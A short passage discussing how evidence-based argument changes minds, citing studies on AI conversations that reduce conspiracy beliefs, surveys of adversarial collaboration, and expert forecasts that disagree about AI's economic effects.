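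Argument can also change minds when there is evidence to support it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that personalised, evidence-based conversations with an AI durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Opposing scientists can go further and design decisive tests together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. These collaborations don't always change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

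The most divisive questions about AI depend on evidence that isn't available yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of today's models would not resolve that disagreement. A committee could still record what each side expects to see by a given date and ask its members again then.
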